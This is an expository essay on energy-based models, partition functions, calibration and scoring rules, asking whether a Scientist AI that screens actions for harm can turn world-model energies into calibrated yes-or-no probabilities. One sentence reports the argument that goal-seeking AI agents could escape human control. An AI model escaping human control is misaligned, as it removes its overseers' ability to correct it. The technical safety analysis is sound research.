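# Normalizing yes-or-no answers versus normalizing high-dimensional observations

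## Energies, probabilities and an AI that answers yes or no

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number, called the energy, to every configuration of a set of variables. The energy is lower when the parts of the configuration fit together better. The variables might be the pixels of a photograph and a label for the object in it, or the frames of a video so far and the frames that could follow. Comparing two energies shows which configuration is more plausible, but not how probable either one is, because energies come in arbitrary units. Getting a probability requires dividing by a total over every alternative, which can be anything from a sum of two terms to an integral that nobody can compute.

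The Scientist AI, a design from AI safety research, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. One intended use is to block an action when the probability of harm is too high, so an error in that probability could let a harmful action through or block a safe one. If an energy function encodes the system's knowledge of the world, the system must convert energies into probabilities.

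### From energy to probability

On any morning, it may or may not have rained overnight, and the grass may be wet or dry. An energy function assigns a number to each of these four configurations. It might assign 1 to rain with wet grass, 3 to no rain with wet grass, 5 to rain with dry grass and 0 to no rain with dry grass.

The weight of a configuration is the exponential of minus its energy. It is proportional to the probability, and the four weights here are about 0.368, 0.050, 0.007 and 1. The partition function, Z, is the sum of the weights over all configurations (an integral, if the variables are continuous), which here comes to 1.424. Divide a weight by Z and the result is a probability: 26% for rain with wet grass. Probabilities that arise in this way form a Gibbs distribution, a name from statistical physics:

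P(c) = exp(−β E(c)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−β E(c′)) over all configurations c′

The constant β is a positive number, the inverse temperature, and the lawn example set it to 1.

Someone who has already seen that the grass is wet needs the probability of rain given wet grass rather than the 26%. The partition function then sums over only the two configurations with wet grass, which gives 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.050), or 88%. The energies are the same as before, and only the partition function has changed. A single energy function can therefore represent a joint distribution or a conditional one, depending on what the partition function sums over. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) presents this as a key property of energy-based models.

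The inverse temperature β sets how strongly a given energy gap affects the probabilities. At β = 2 the 88% becomes 98%, and at β = 0.5 it becomes 73%, but rain remains the more likely answer in each case. Doubling every energy has the same effect as doubling β, so we can fix β at 1 and let the energy function set the scale. Adding 10 to every energy shrinks all the weights, and therefore Z, by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Only relative energies matter, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives from the requirement that probabilities add up to one.

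### When a stated probability is a good one

Probabilities that add up to one can still be badly wrong about the world. The usual minimum standard is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of 100 events, of which roughly 60 should happen. Formally, it defines predictions as calibrated over a given set of events if they sum to the number of those events that occur.

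Whether a forecaster passes depends on the set of events chosen. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to fifty events, of which 5 happen, and 10% to fifty others, of which 45 happen. The predictions sum to 50 and 50 events occur, so the forecaster passes on the full hundred even though 90 of the forecasts favored the wrong outcome. Calibration therefore ordinarily has a stricter meaning, which requires a match within each group of events given the same probability. Even that is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

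Scoring rules detect what calibration misses. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The idea began in meteorology. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule under which forecasters could not gain by being dishonest, in 1950. The Brier score is the squared distance (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% is penalized 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel credit to Good in 1952, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual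 outcome. For the same 70% forecast, the penalties are 0.36 and 1.20.

A forecaster minimizes the expected Brier penalty by reporting what they believe. If they believe 70% and report 70%, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.25, and in general the increase is the square of the difference between report and belief. Penalizing the absolute difference between report and outcome would instead encourage exaggeration, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

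The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but they treat extreme errors differently. If a forecaster gives 0% to an event that then happens, the penalty is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data, so the choice between rules has to depend on the use. For a system that screens actions for rare disasters, the logarithmic score's heavy penalty for false reassurance is arguably a merit. Neither score can be computed from an energy alone. At β = 1, for example, the logarithmic score of an outcome is its energy plus log Z, where Z is the partition function.

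### Four questions, one of which needs normalizing

Much work with energy-based models omits Z on principle. The best-known advocate of this approach is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) sorts the questions a model can answer into four types. In each, X is something observed, such as an image, and Y is the answer.

| Type | The question | What the energies must get right |
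|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which Y fits this X best? | The correct answer has the lowest energy |
| Ranking | Does Y₁ or Y₂ fit this X better? | All the answers stand in the right order |
| Detection | Does this Y fit this X? | Energy rises as the fit gets worse, so that a threshold can separate yes from no |
| Conditional density | How probable is each Y, given X? | Gaps in energy match ratios of probability |

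Decisions and rankings depend only on the order of the weights, and dividing all the weights for one X by the same positive number doesn't change that order. A robot whose energies are 2 for steering left, 4 for going straight and 7 for steering right will steer left, because that option has the lowest energy. If the energy for going straight drops to 2.1, the Gibbs probability of "left" falls from 88% to 52%, but this doesn't affect the robot's choice, because left still has the lowest energy.

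Detection is a less clear case because it looks so much like a yes-or-no question. A face detector compares the energy of the label "face" with a threshold. The builders do not know the threshold in advance, so LeCun and colleagues require training to produce energies that increase steadily as an image looks less like a face. The detector then answers yes or no, without a degree of confidence. A yes-or-no question therefore needs normalizing only if the asker wants a probability. A threshold on the energy is enough for a verdict, but an answer such as "yes, with probability 0.88" requires a conditional density over the two possible answers.

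The tutorial links conditional density to cases where the output goes to a human decision maker or to a separately built system. Energies from two separately trained models need not share a scale, so when they are added, one model may dominate merely because of its units. LeCun and colleagues concede that, although there are several ways to bring the scales into line, the only consistent one is to turn the energies of all possible outputs into a normalized distribution. They describe this as very demanding and advise against it where the application does not require it. Normalization is required when an AI reports the risk of an action to a human overseer or to a program that can veto the action.

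Normalizing does not make probabilities accurate. LeCun and colleagues state that their quality depends on how the energy function was estimated from data, not on the conversion. Doubling all the energies in the lawn example gives a second distribution that also sums to one, but the probability of rain given wet grass is 98% instead of 88%. At most one of these probabilities can match how often it has rained when the grass is wet.

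Some energy functions cannot be converted into probabilities. In their 2004 lecture slides, *Loss Functions for Energy-Based Models*, LeCun and Huang compare two models of the relation Y = X². In one, the energy grows with the square of the error, which corresponds to a Gaussian distribution. In the other, the energy levels off at a ceiling. Both models pick the same answers, but in the second the weights do not approach zero as Y goes to infinity, so their integral diverges and there is no finite Z to divide by. This cannot happen with a finite set of answers and finite energies.

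LeCun objects most strongly to normalizing over inputs (X). The 2004 slides say that nobody should ever have to do it, because "normalization in high dimensional spaces is silly". If the task is to label a photograph, the probability of that photograph among all possible photographs is useless, very hard to compute, and restrictive, because few models have a partition function that anyone can evaluate. LeCun and Huang accept that a conditional probability of Y given X must sum to one over Y, but they see no reason to estimate it over the full range of Y when the aim is only to pick the best answer. In models that predict video, the output is also high-dimensional, so normalizing over Y becomes as hard as normalizing over X. *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), a talk at New York University, calls probabilistic models intractable in high-dimensional continuous domains.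 *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) contrasts video with text, where a distribution over the next word is easy because the number of words is finite. LeCun considers a distribution over all possible video frames mathematically intractable. A yes-or-no answer is like the next word in this respect, since it has only two possible values. For video, LeCun's remedy is to predict an abstract representation that leaves out the unpredictable detail, and *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a lecture from April 2026, still advises researchers to abandon probabilistic models in favor of energy-based ones.

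### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, has built a safety proposal around probabilities, the kind of output LeCun would rather avoid. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents with goals of their own could escape human control, and propose a system without goals that explains observations. Its world model generates theories of how the observed data came about, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions.

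Both components follow Bayesian probability. A theory's posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data, is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the theory is true. The prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If it halves with each added bit, a theory ten bits longer than a rival that explains the data equally well has about a thousandth of the rival's weight. To answer a question, the inference machine should average the predictions of all theories, weighted by their posterior probability. If two theories are equally well supported, and one puts the chance that an action does harm at 80% while the other puts it at 2%, the answer is 41%. Bengio and colleagues count this as a safety advantage, since ordinary training can produce a network that relies on only one of the two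 theories.

Prior times likelihood is only proportional to a theory's probability. It is a weight in the sense defined above, and minus its logarithm is an energy. Converting it to a probability requires dividing by its sum over all theories, which is a partition function, Z. Bengio and colleagues regard enumerating all theories as intractable, so the Bayesian side of the field has the same problem with Z that LeCun complains of, but cannot ignore it.

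*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a more formal account. It describes the world with a vast collection of Boolean (true-or-false) variables, each named by a natural-language statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." "Red is the best color" does not qualify because it asserts no definite property of the world, but the statement that a certain person prefers red does qualify. Most text enters the training data in a similar form, as a record that somebody said something, and the truth of what they said remains an open hypothesis.

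The core of the system is the Predictor, a network that takes a query (x, y), where x is the context and y the proposition, and returns a number Q(y | x) between 0 and 1. For the lawn, x would be "the grass is wet this morning" and y "it rained last night". The Predictor is trained on an objective whose unique minimum is the Bayesian posterior, to bring Q(y | x) close to the posterior probability of y given x and the dataset. Ordinary code around the Predictor can withhold an answer, for instance when releasing it would raise the log-odds of some harm (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm) by more than a set threshold. The reliability of such a rule depends on the accuracy of the probabilities it uses.

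Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to be honest, meaning calibrated, fair and non-strategic. They add that an honest answer can still be mistaken, because the posterior can be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is bad. Events that the Predictor gives a 70% probability may therefore not happen 70% of the time, for two reasons. The network may not match the posterior, an error that more computation should reduce, or the posterior may not match the world, which computation alone will not fix.

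An earlier essay, Bengio and Hu's *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* (2023), shows most clearly where energies could enter this design. It argues for keeping the world model separate from the inference machine because the two have opposite requirements. The world model should be compact, with no more content than the data support. The inference machine should be as large as is practical, since it has to find good answers quickly in an enormous space. In their example, the game of Go, a few simple rules make up the world model, but playing at champion level takes a very large network. Large language models use one network for both jobs, which Bengio and Hu consider a weakness.

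They also allow that the world model might be an energy function E(query, solution), a neural network that measures how compatible a proposed solution is with a query. This is the E(Y, X) of LeCun's tutorial with different variable names. The 2025 proposal is also compatible with this option, because Bengio and colleagues expect to train the inference machine with amortized inference, which can work from a target given only as an energy function. In amortized inference, a network learns in advance to give answers that would otherwise need a long search or sum for each question. The 2026 paper defines its target through causal models and a prior over them, so the research program allows an energy-based world model but has not settled on one.

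In such a system, LeCun's half supplies energies, but Bengio's half has to give users probabilities. There are only two answers to normalize, but each covers a huge number of ways the world could be. "It rained last night" is true whether there was a drizzle at midnight or a storm at four, and whether the sprinkler was on or off, and the energy function scores each of these worlds separately. Can a Scientist AI give calibrated probabilities for propositions when its world model provides only energies and nobody can add up the weights of all the worlds in which a proposition is true?

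## What it costs to normalize two answers and what it costs to normalize a video

### Two answers

Suppose an energy function gives "yes" an energy of 2.0 and "no" an energy of 3.5. The weights are 0.1353 and 0.0302, so the partition function is 0.1655 and the probability of yes is about 82%. The same number follows from the energy gap alone:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3.5 − 2.0))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

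The gap of 1.5 between the two energies is the log-odds of yes, and adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. Normalizing them takes at most two subtractions, an exponential, an addition and a division, however complicated the network that produced them.

As with the lawn, the resulting probability may not be calibrated. Doubling the inverse temperature raises it from 82% to 95%, and we would need a record of outcomes to tell which figure is right, if either is. Normalizing two answers is trivial, but getting the gap between them right is hard.

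The example also assumes that each answer has a single energy. If the model scores whole images or video clips instead, normalization involves many more than two energies.

### How many images and videos there are

A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, a common format for handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with two possible values each, so there are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible images. A computer that had evaluated the energies of a billion billion images per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 by now.

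Normalizing over videos takes far more computation than normalizing over two answers. A clip of 16 frames, each 64 by 64 pixels in 8-bit color, lasts less than a second at normal speed and contains 16 × 64 × 64 × 3 = 196,608 color values. Each value has 256 possible levels, so no computer will ever add up the weights of all 256^196,608 possible clips, or about 10^473,000, one at a time.

Estimating Z from a random sample of configurations can give a value that is far too low. Z equals the number of configurations times their average weight. Small samples work for averages in polls because no voter counts for more than one vote, but in an energy-based model a tiny share of the configurations may hold almost all the weight. Suppose that out of 10^12 configurations, 1,000 have a weight of 10^12 and the rest have a weight of 1, so Z is about 10^15. In 999 cases out of 1,000, a uniform random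 sample of a million configurations will contain only weights of 1. The estimate of Z will then be 10^12, a thousand times too low, and the usual error bar will be zero because all the sampled weights are equal.

Real images are a far more extreme case. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) estimates that about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible 64-by-64-pixel grayscale images resemble those in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test vision models. A uniformly random image has about a 10^−4,680 chance of being one of them, and otherwise looks like static.

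### Annealed importance sampling

Importance sampling favors configurations that are more likely to have high weight. It draws them from a simpler distribution with a computable partition function, then divides each configuration's weight in the target model by its weight in the simpler one. The average of these quotients estimates the ratio of the two partition functions. But Salakhutdinov and Murray (2008), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks*, warn that in high dimensions the estimate has a very large or even infinite variance unless the simpler distribution is a near-perfect approximation of the target.

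Suppose the target switches on each of 784 pixels independently with probability 0.9, and the simple distribution does so with probability 0.5. The mismatch is modest for any one pixel, but the mismatches multiply across pixels, so it takes about 10^168 samples before the typical error is no larger than the quantity being estimated.

Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, replaced the single big jump with many small ones. The method uses a sequence of distributions that leads from the simple one to the target. One way to build it is to blend the two energy functions, with a share for the target that rises slowly from 0 to 1. A run then goes as follows:

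1. Draw a configuration from the simple distribution.
2. Divide its weight under the next distribution in the sequence by its weight under the current one, and record the quotient.
3. Move on to that next distribution, and change the configuration by random moves that leave this distribution as it is, for instance by redrawing pixels given the values of the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until step 2 has used the weight under the target, then multiply all the recorded quotients.

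The estimate of Z is the average product over many runs, multiplied by the partition function of the simple distribution. The partition functions of the distributions in between aren't needed. For the 784 independent pixels, a run of 1,000 steps has a typical error of about 100% if every move redraws all the pixels, and averaging 100 runs reduces this to about 10%. Those runs take 100,000 steps in total and give a more accurate estimate than 10^168 samples would have.

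Salakhutdinov and Murray tried the method on restricted Boltzmann machines, then a standard building block of deep learning. These energy-based models have a layer of visible units, here the pixels of a handwritten digit, and a layer of hidden units that capture patterns among the pixels. For three small machines, they could compute log Z exactly and compare it with the estimates. Using 14,500 intermediate distributions and 100 runs, which took about three minutes on a processor of the time, they estimated 279.57 against a true value of 279.59, 307.63 against 307.47, and 256.52 against 255.41.

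Two of these are excellent, but the third is off by 1.11, which makes Z three times too large. Whether that matters depends on how Z is used. If the total weight of one answer in the opening example were wrong by a factor of three, the 82% would become about 60% or 93%.

For machines with 500 hidden units, no exact value of Z was available to check the estimates against, and Salakhutdinov and Murray acknowledge that the method's own error estimate could mislead. Still, estimating Z made it possible to compare training methods. Machines trained with the usual fast method gave unseen digits an average log-probability of about −126, while those trained with a slower method reached −86.

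The estimate of log Z is also too low on average, because the estimate of Z is right on average and the logarithm flattens out as its argument grows. *Empirical Analysis of Sampling Based Estimators for Evaluating RBMs* (2015) derives this from Jensen's inequality, and uses Markov's inequality to show that the chance of overestimating log Z by 5 or more is below 0.7%. There is no such bound on the chance of a large underestimate, which makes every probability too high. An underestimate can happen when the random moves never reach some cluster of plausible configurations, and nothing in the samples shows that the cluster was missed.

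### Normalizing one piece at a time

The exact values for the small machines came from a sum over 2^784 images. This sum is tractable because the pixels are independent of each other once the hidden units have fixed values, so the sum over images becomes a product of 784 sums with two terms each. There is one such product to add up for each setting of the hidden units, and 25 hidden units have about 34 million settings. Whether Z is tractable therefore depends both on the number of alternatives and on whether the energy function has a structure that allows shortcuts.

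Some models are built to avoid summing over every possible output. A typical language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it normalizes over the V tokens in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities. The products already sum to one over all texts of length T. Whatever the earlier tokens are, the probabilities for the last one sum to one, so it drops out of the total, and then each earlier token drops out in turn. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) contrasts this with assigning an energy to the whole sequence, which requires a sum over all sequences to normalize. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 100 tokens, the locally normalized model sums 5 million terms, while the global sum has about 10^470.

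The same argument applies to video. A model that generates the 16-frame clip one color value at a time can compute the exact probability of any one of the 10^473,000 possible clips with 196,608 sums of 256 terms each, or about 50 million terms in all. PixelCNN, a model from 2016, works this way for still images. LeCun's claim that a distribution over all possible video frames is mathematically intractable is therefore too strong. He compares a single word with a whole frame, but a whole page of text also has far too many alternatives to sum over, and a single color value has fewer alternatives than a word.

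*Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) explains that autoregressive and energy-based models both have to normalize. For a text of T tokens from a vocabulary of V, an autoregressive model computes T sums of V terms each, while an energy-based model computes a single sum of V^T terms. The drawback of normalizing one token at a time is that the model commits to each token before it has seen the rest. LeCun has argued that errors then compound. If each token has an independent 1% chance of an error that the model cannot repair, only 37% of 100-token texts are free of errors. Miranda accepts the algebra but doubts the assumptions, because a system that checks its work can go back and try again. Whether errors compound is a separate question from how much computation the normalizing constant Z requires.

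Normalizing flows avoid the sum in another way. A flow starts with random noise of known density and passes it through a series of reversible transformations until it looks like data. Where a transformation stretches space by a factor of two, the density halves, so the total probability stays at one. To find the probability density of an image, the model runs the transformations backwards and multiplies the stretching factors. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) groups flows with models that work piece by piece, since both keep probabilities tractable by design. This restricts flows to reversible transformations whose stretching factors are quick to compute.

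The negative logarithm of any such probability is an energy whose partition function is exactly 1. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* accordingly treats both kinds as energy-based models that differ from the rest mostly in how they handle the partition function and sampling. LeCun calls one way of building a distribution over images intractable, but other ways have been in use for years.

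### A normalized energy for photographs

Guth and colleagues kept an energy function that scores the whole image at once, and found an indirect way to set its normalizing constant, Z. They started from diffusion models, a common type of image generator that learns to remove random noise from images. A good denoiser's output gives the gradient of the energy, which is how much the energy changes when a pixel changes slightly. Z doesn't affect the gradient, because log Z is the same for every image, so the model can be trained without computing it.

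When an energy landscape has two valleys with no data between them, the gradient alone gives the shape of each valley but not their relative depth. Guth and colleagues showed this with data from two overlaid 1,000-dimensional Gaussian distributions, one with four times the spread of the other. A network that learned only the gradient got their relative energies wrong, and retraining it from a different random start gave a different answer. If one valley held the worlds where it rained and the other the worlds where it didn't, the log-odds of rain would be arbitrary.

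Guth and colleagues also train the network on a second quantity, the change in energy as the noise gets stronger. With enough noise the two valleys merge into one, so following the energies up to strong noise and back down gives the difference in depth. This training also helps find the normalizing constant. At the strongest noise level the original image hardly matters, and the noisy images follow a Gaussian distribution whose average energy is (d/2) log(2πe t), where d is the number of dimensions and t is the variance of the noise. Guth and colleagues shift all the network's energies so that the average at that level matches this value. Because the second training target keeps the total weight the same at every noise level, the same shift should normalize the energies of clean images too.

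The model scored 3.36 bits per dimension on color photographs from ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. This is the base-2 logarithmic score averaged over the color values, and lower is better. A model that assigned every image the same probability would score 8. PixelCNN scores 3.57, and TarFlow, the best flow in the comparison, scores 2.99. Differences in how researchers prepare the images and compute the score can shift these figures by half a bit or more, so the ranking is only rough.

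The network computed the probabilities of 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while an ordinary diffusion model needs at least 3 hours and 20 minutes because it has to add up contributions from many noise levels. Training took longer, at 120 hours instead of 32. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly the same probability to each image, so the values are unlikely to be an accident of the training set, although both networks could share a bias.

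Guth and colleagues do not claim exact normalization. They have no proof that their training objective leads to accurate energies, and nothing controls the energies of images unlike the training data, even though those images could contribute some of the total weight.

The model is also of little help with yes-or-no questions. Suppose photographs fall into two classes and we want to know how common each class is. The density at a photograph depends on the frequency of its class divided by the volume the class occupies in image space, and in high dimensions volume has a much larger effect than frequency. If the images of one class vary 1% more than those of the other in each of 4,096 dimensions, their energy is higher by about 41, whereas making a class four times as frequent lowers its energy by only 1.4.

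Guth and colleagues estimate their model's error as equivalent to a factor of about 10^41 in the density of a single image. This is tiny compared with the range of densities across their test photographs, a factor of about 10^14,000, but it is about 500 times too large for estimating class frequencies to within 10%. They note that frequencies are easy to learn directly from data. For example, one can count the photographs that contain a dog.

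The most probable photographs in the test set show small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least probable ones are full of dense texture. The probability mostly reflects how much detail an image has. So LeCun looks wrong that nobody can compute the probability of a photograph among all possible photographs, but largely right that this probability is of little use for saying what the photograph shows.

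In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026) extend this line of research to conditional densities, which are closer to what a question-answering system needs. They work with photographs that are blurred or have parts missing. By Bayes' rule, the density of the original given the damaged photograph contains a partition function that depends on the kind of damage. Their network takes as an input the pattern of the damage, represented as noise that is stronger in some pixels or spatial frequencies than in others. They train it on how the energy changes with this pattern, which determines all the partition functions up to a single constant, and they set that constant at strong noise as before.

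Normalized probabilities from one network can be used to compare explanations of the same picture, such as two blurs. The noise patterns have to be simple, because a general one would have millions of parameters even for a small image. Most of the images are 64 by 64 pixels, and one collection of cat pictures is 192 by 192. Both groups work with still images, and a 16-frame clip has 16 times as many color values as a single frame.

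### What a next-token score has to contain

Normalizing a sequence piece by piece takes little computation, but it can give different probabilities from an energy function that scores whole sequences. Suppose a building has two doors, with one exit behind the left door and nine behind the right, and all ten routes have a weight of 1. Normalizing over complete routes gives each route a probability of 10%, so a person goes through the right door with a probability of 90%. A model that normalizes at each step has to choose the door first. If it scores the doors equally, without considering the exits behind them, each door gets 50%, and so does the single exit on the left.

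To give the correct answer, the score for the right door must include the logarithm of 9, where 9 is the total weight of everything behind that door. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove the general result that any energy function for whole sequences has an exact token-by-token counterpart, in which the score of each next token is its own contribution plus the logarithm of the total weight of all possible continuations. The token-by-token model needs no global partition function because each score already contains a partition function for the rest of the sequence.

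The computation needed to convert one kind of model into the other depends on the direction. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a sequence of length T, going from token scores to a sequence energy takes about V × T operations, because it only requires subtracting sums that the model already computes. Going from a sequence energy to token scores takes on the order of V^T operations, because it requires summing over all possible continuations. Language models avoid this sum by learning from examples. If 90% of the training sequences that share a prefix continue with the same token, the network learns to give that token a probability of 90% without summing over the continuations.

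Blondel and colleagues prove that both kinds of model, when fitted perfectly to the same data, reach the same distribution. They confirmed this on language models small enough to compute the partition function exactly, where the two also improved at almost the same rate during training. But the proof assumes networks that can represent any function. A real network has to predict the total weight of all continuations from the preceding tokens alone, and how much harder this is than scoring a finished sequence is an open question. If every score is within ε of its correct value, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is at most 2Tε, a bound that grows with the sequence length T.

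A Scientist AI with an energy-based world model would have to convert energies into probabilities, which takes more computation than the reverse. It can't learn the frequencies from examples instead if the question is about something that has rarely or never happened.

The claim that nobody can normalize a distribution over videos therefore holds for exact values of Z in models that assign one unrestricted energy to each complete video. Hardness theorems make it unlikely that any fast method works for every such energy function. The claim fails for models that generate a video piece by piece, for flows, and for energy functions with enough structure to break up the sum. For learned energies of small photographs, there are good approximations, but they have no guarantees. Even with a model that gives an exact probability for every video, finding the probability that it rained requires adding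 up the probabilities of all the videos in which it did.

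## Writing a proposition's probability in terms of the world model's energies

A world model that scores complete videos assigns an energy to each video but not to a statement such as "it rained last night", so the statement's probability has to come from the videos' energies.

### The ratio formula

A complete configuration of the world model's variables is a possible world. As with the lawn, the context x of a yes-or-no query leaves only the worlds that agree with it. The proposition y is true in some of those worlds and false in the rest. If Z_yes is the total weight of the worlds where y is true, and Z_no the total weight of the worlds where it is false, then

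P(y | x) = Z_yes / (Z_yes + Z_no)

The free energy of an answer is minus the logarithm of its total weight, so F_yes = −log Z_yes and F_no = −log Z_no. The log-odds of yes are the difference between them:

log-odds of y given x = F_no − F_yes

This has the same form as the calculation that turned energies of 2.0 and 3.5 into a probability of 82%, with free energies in place of energies. The final division is still trivial, but Z_yes and Z_no are themselves partition functions, and for the 16-frame clip they together have about 10^473,000 terms.

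The partition function over all worlds, Z, does not appear in the odds. Without any context, the probability of yes is Z_yes / Z and the probability of no is Z_no / Z, so Z cancels when we divide one by the other. Any factor shared by Z_yes and Z_no also cancels, which can save a lot of computation. Suppose the energy is the sum of two functions, one of rain and grass and one of 1,000 coin tosses in a distant town. Summing over the coin tosses multiplies Z_yes and Z_no by the same factor, so we don't have to compute it. If rain affects the coins, however, the factors differ, and the log-odds must include the logarithm of their ratio.

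### Eight worlds

Take a model with three binary variables and the following weights:

| World | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let the proposition be that the first variable is 1. It holds in the last four worlds, so Z_yes is 4, Z_no is 16 and the probability is 4/20 = 0.20. Taking negative logarithms of Z_yes and Z_no gives F_yes = −1.39 and F_no = −2.77. The log-odds are therefore −1.39, which again corresponds to a probability of 0.20.

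Comparing only the highest-weight world on each side gives the wrong probability when the weight is spread differently on the two sides. Here, the highest-weight world where the proposition is true has a weight of 1 and the highest-weight world where it is false has a weight of 8, so the comparison gives 1/9, or 11%. But the yes side has four worlds of equal weight, for a total of 4, and the no side's highest-weight world has half of that side's weight, for a total of 16. The correct probability is therefore 4/20, or 20%.

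The error grows quickly with the number of details that can vary. Suppose the best dry world's energy is 10 lower than the best rainy world's, and all the dry world's details are fixed. In the rainy worlds, 20 yes-or-no details, such as whether a given puddle formed, can vary freely without changing the energy. The shortcut gives rain a probability of 0.0045%. But there are 2^20 rainy worlds, about a million, and together they outweigh the dry one by 48 to 1, so the probability of rain is 98%.

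*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* represents "A or B" by the soft minimum of two energies, −log(exp(−E_A) + exp(−E_B)), which is at most log 2 below the smaller of the two. A proposition that holds in N worlds is an "or" with N parts, so its free energy can be up to log N below its lowest energy. For the 16-frame clip, this gap can be as large as about a million. So an energy-based model that only searches for the lowest energy can't supply the log-odds, however good the search. LeCun's 2006 tutorial usually handles hidden variables by taking the lowest energy over their possible values. That is enough to pick an answer, and it agrees with the full sum when the inverse temperature β is very large, but in general it doesn't give the probability.

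### Which worlds count as yes

The formula assumes that we can tell whether y is true in a given world. In the Predictor paper of 2026, a world is a setting of Boolean variables named by statements, so we can look up the variable for y. A video has no such variable, so we must supply a function t(c) that gives the probability that it rained, given clip c. Z_yes is then the sum over all clips of t(c) times the weight of c, and Z_no is the sum of (1 − t(c)) times the same weight.

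Small errors in t matter most for rare events. Suppose rainy clips have one thousandth of the total weight, and t is correctly 1 for all of them but is 0.01 instead of 0 for every dry clip. The computed probability of rain is then 1.1%, eleven times the true value, even though both totals are exact.

We can impose the context by adding a penalty C to the energy of every world that contradicts it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* uses penalties of this kind to represent sets, and adds them to represent "and". A penalty of 20 divides a world's weight by about 500 million. But if worlds that contradict the context outnumber those consistent with it by 10^12 to 1, and all had equal weight before the penalty, the contradicting worlds still hold more than 99.9% of the total weight. To rule out a world completely, we have to leave it out of the sum, which is the same as making C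 infinite.

### Events and descriptions

Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to give the probability that an event happens, rather than the probability of a sentence that describes it. "It rained last night" and "rain fell last night" describe the same event and are true in the same worlds, so they are equally likely to be true. But their probabilities as strings of words can be very different, because people write one more often than the other.

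Suppose it rains on 30% of nights and somebody keeps a diary. After a rainy night, they write "it rained" 40% of the time and never write "it did not rain". The rest of the time, they use different words or don't mention the weather. After a dry night, they write "it rained" 1% of the time, by mistake, and "it did not rain" 2% of the time, since few people record that nothing happened. The probability of finding "it rained" is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.127, and the probability of "it did not rain" is 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. If we normalize over these two sentences, "it rained" gets 0.127 / 0.141, or 90%.

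The probability of rain is 30%, although the two numbers add up to one and may describe the diary perfectly. In the ratio formula, Z_yes has to include every world where it rained, regardless of what is written in the diary. A sentence's energy, such as its negative log probability under a language model, can't replace the free energy of the event.

Asking for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", removes differences in wording, but people's answers can still differ from the truth, so the 2026 paper treats the two separately.

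### Recovering Z from yes-or-no answers

Because Z cancels from the odds, one might hope that a system could answer every yes-or-no question without solving the problem of computing Z. The model with eight worlds shows why it can't. Suppose a machine answers any yes-or-no question about the three variables exactly, and that we can also look up the weight of one world, 000, which is 8. We ask three questions:

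1. What is the probability that the first variable is 0? The answer is 16/20 = 0.8.
2. Given that, what is the probability that the second is 0? The answer is 12/16 = 0.75.
3. Given both, what is the probability that the third is 0? The answer is 8/12 = 2/3.

By the chain rule of probability, the product of the answers, 0.4, is the probability of world 000. That probability is also 8/Z, so

Z = 8 / (0.8 × 0.75 × 2/3) = 20

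Any other world gives the same result. Starting from 111 and asking about the variables in reverse order gives 0.4, 3/8 and 1/3, whose product is 0.05. The weight of 111 is 1, and 1/0.05 is 20 again.

With n binary variables, n answers and one weight are enough to compute Z. For the black-and-white digits with 784 pixels, a machine that answered all conditional queries exactly would replace a sum over 10^236 images with 784 queries and some multiplication. If Z is hard to compute, at least one of those queries must be hard too, likely an early one, since the last query requires comparing only two images.

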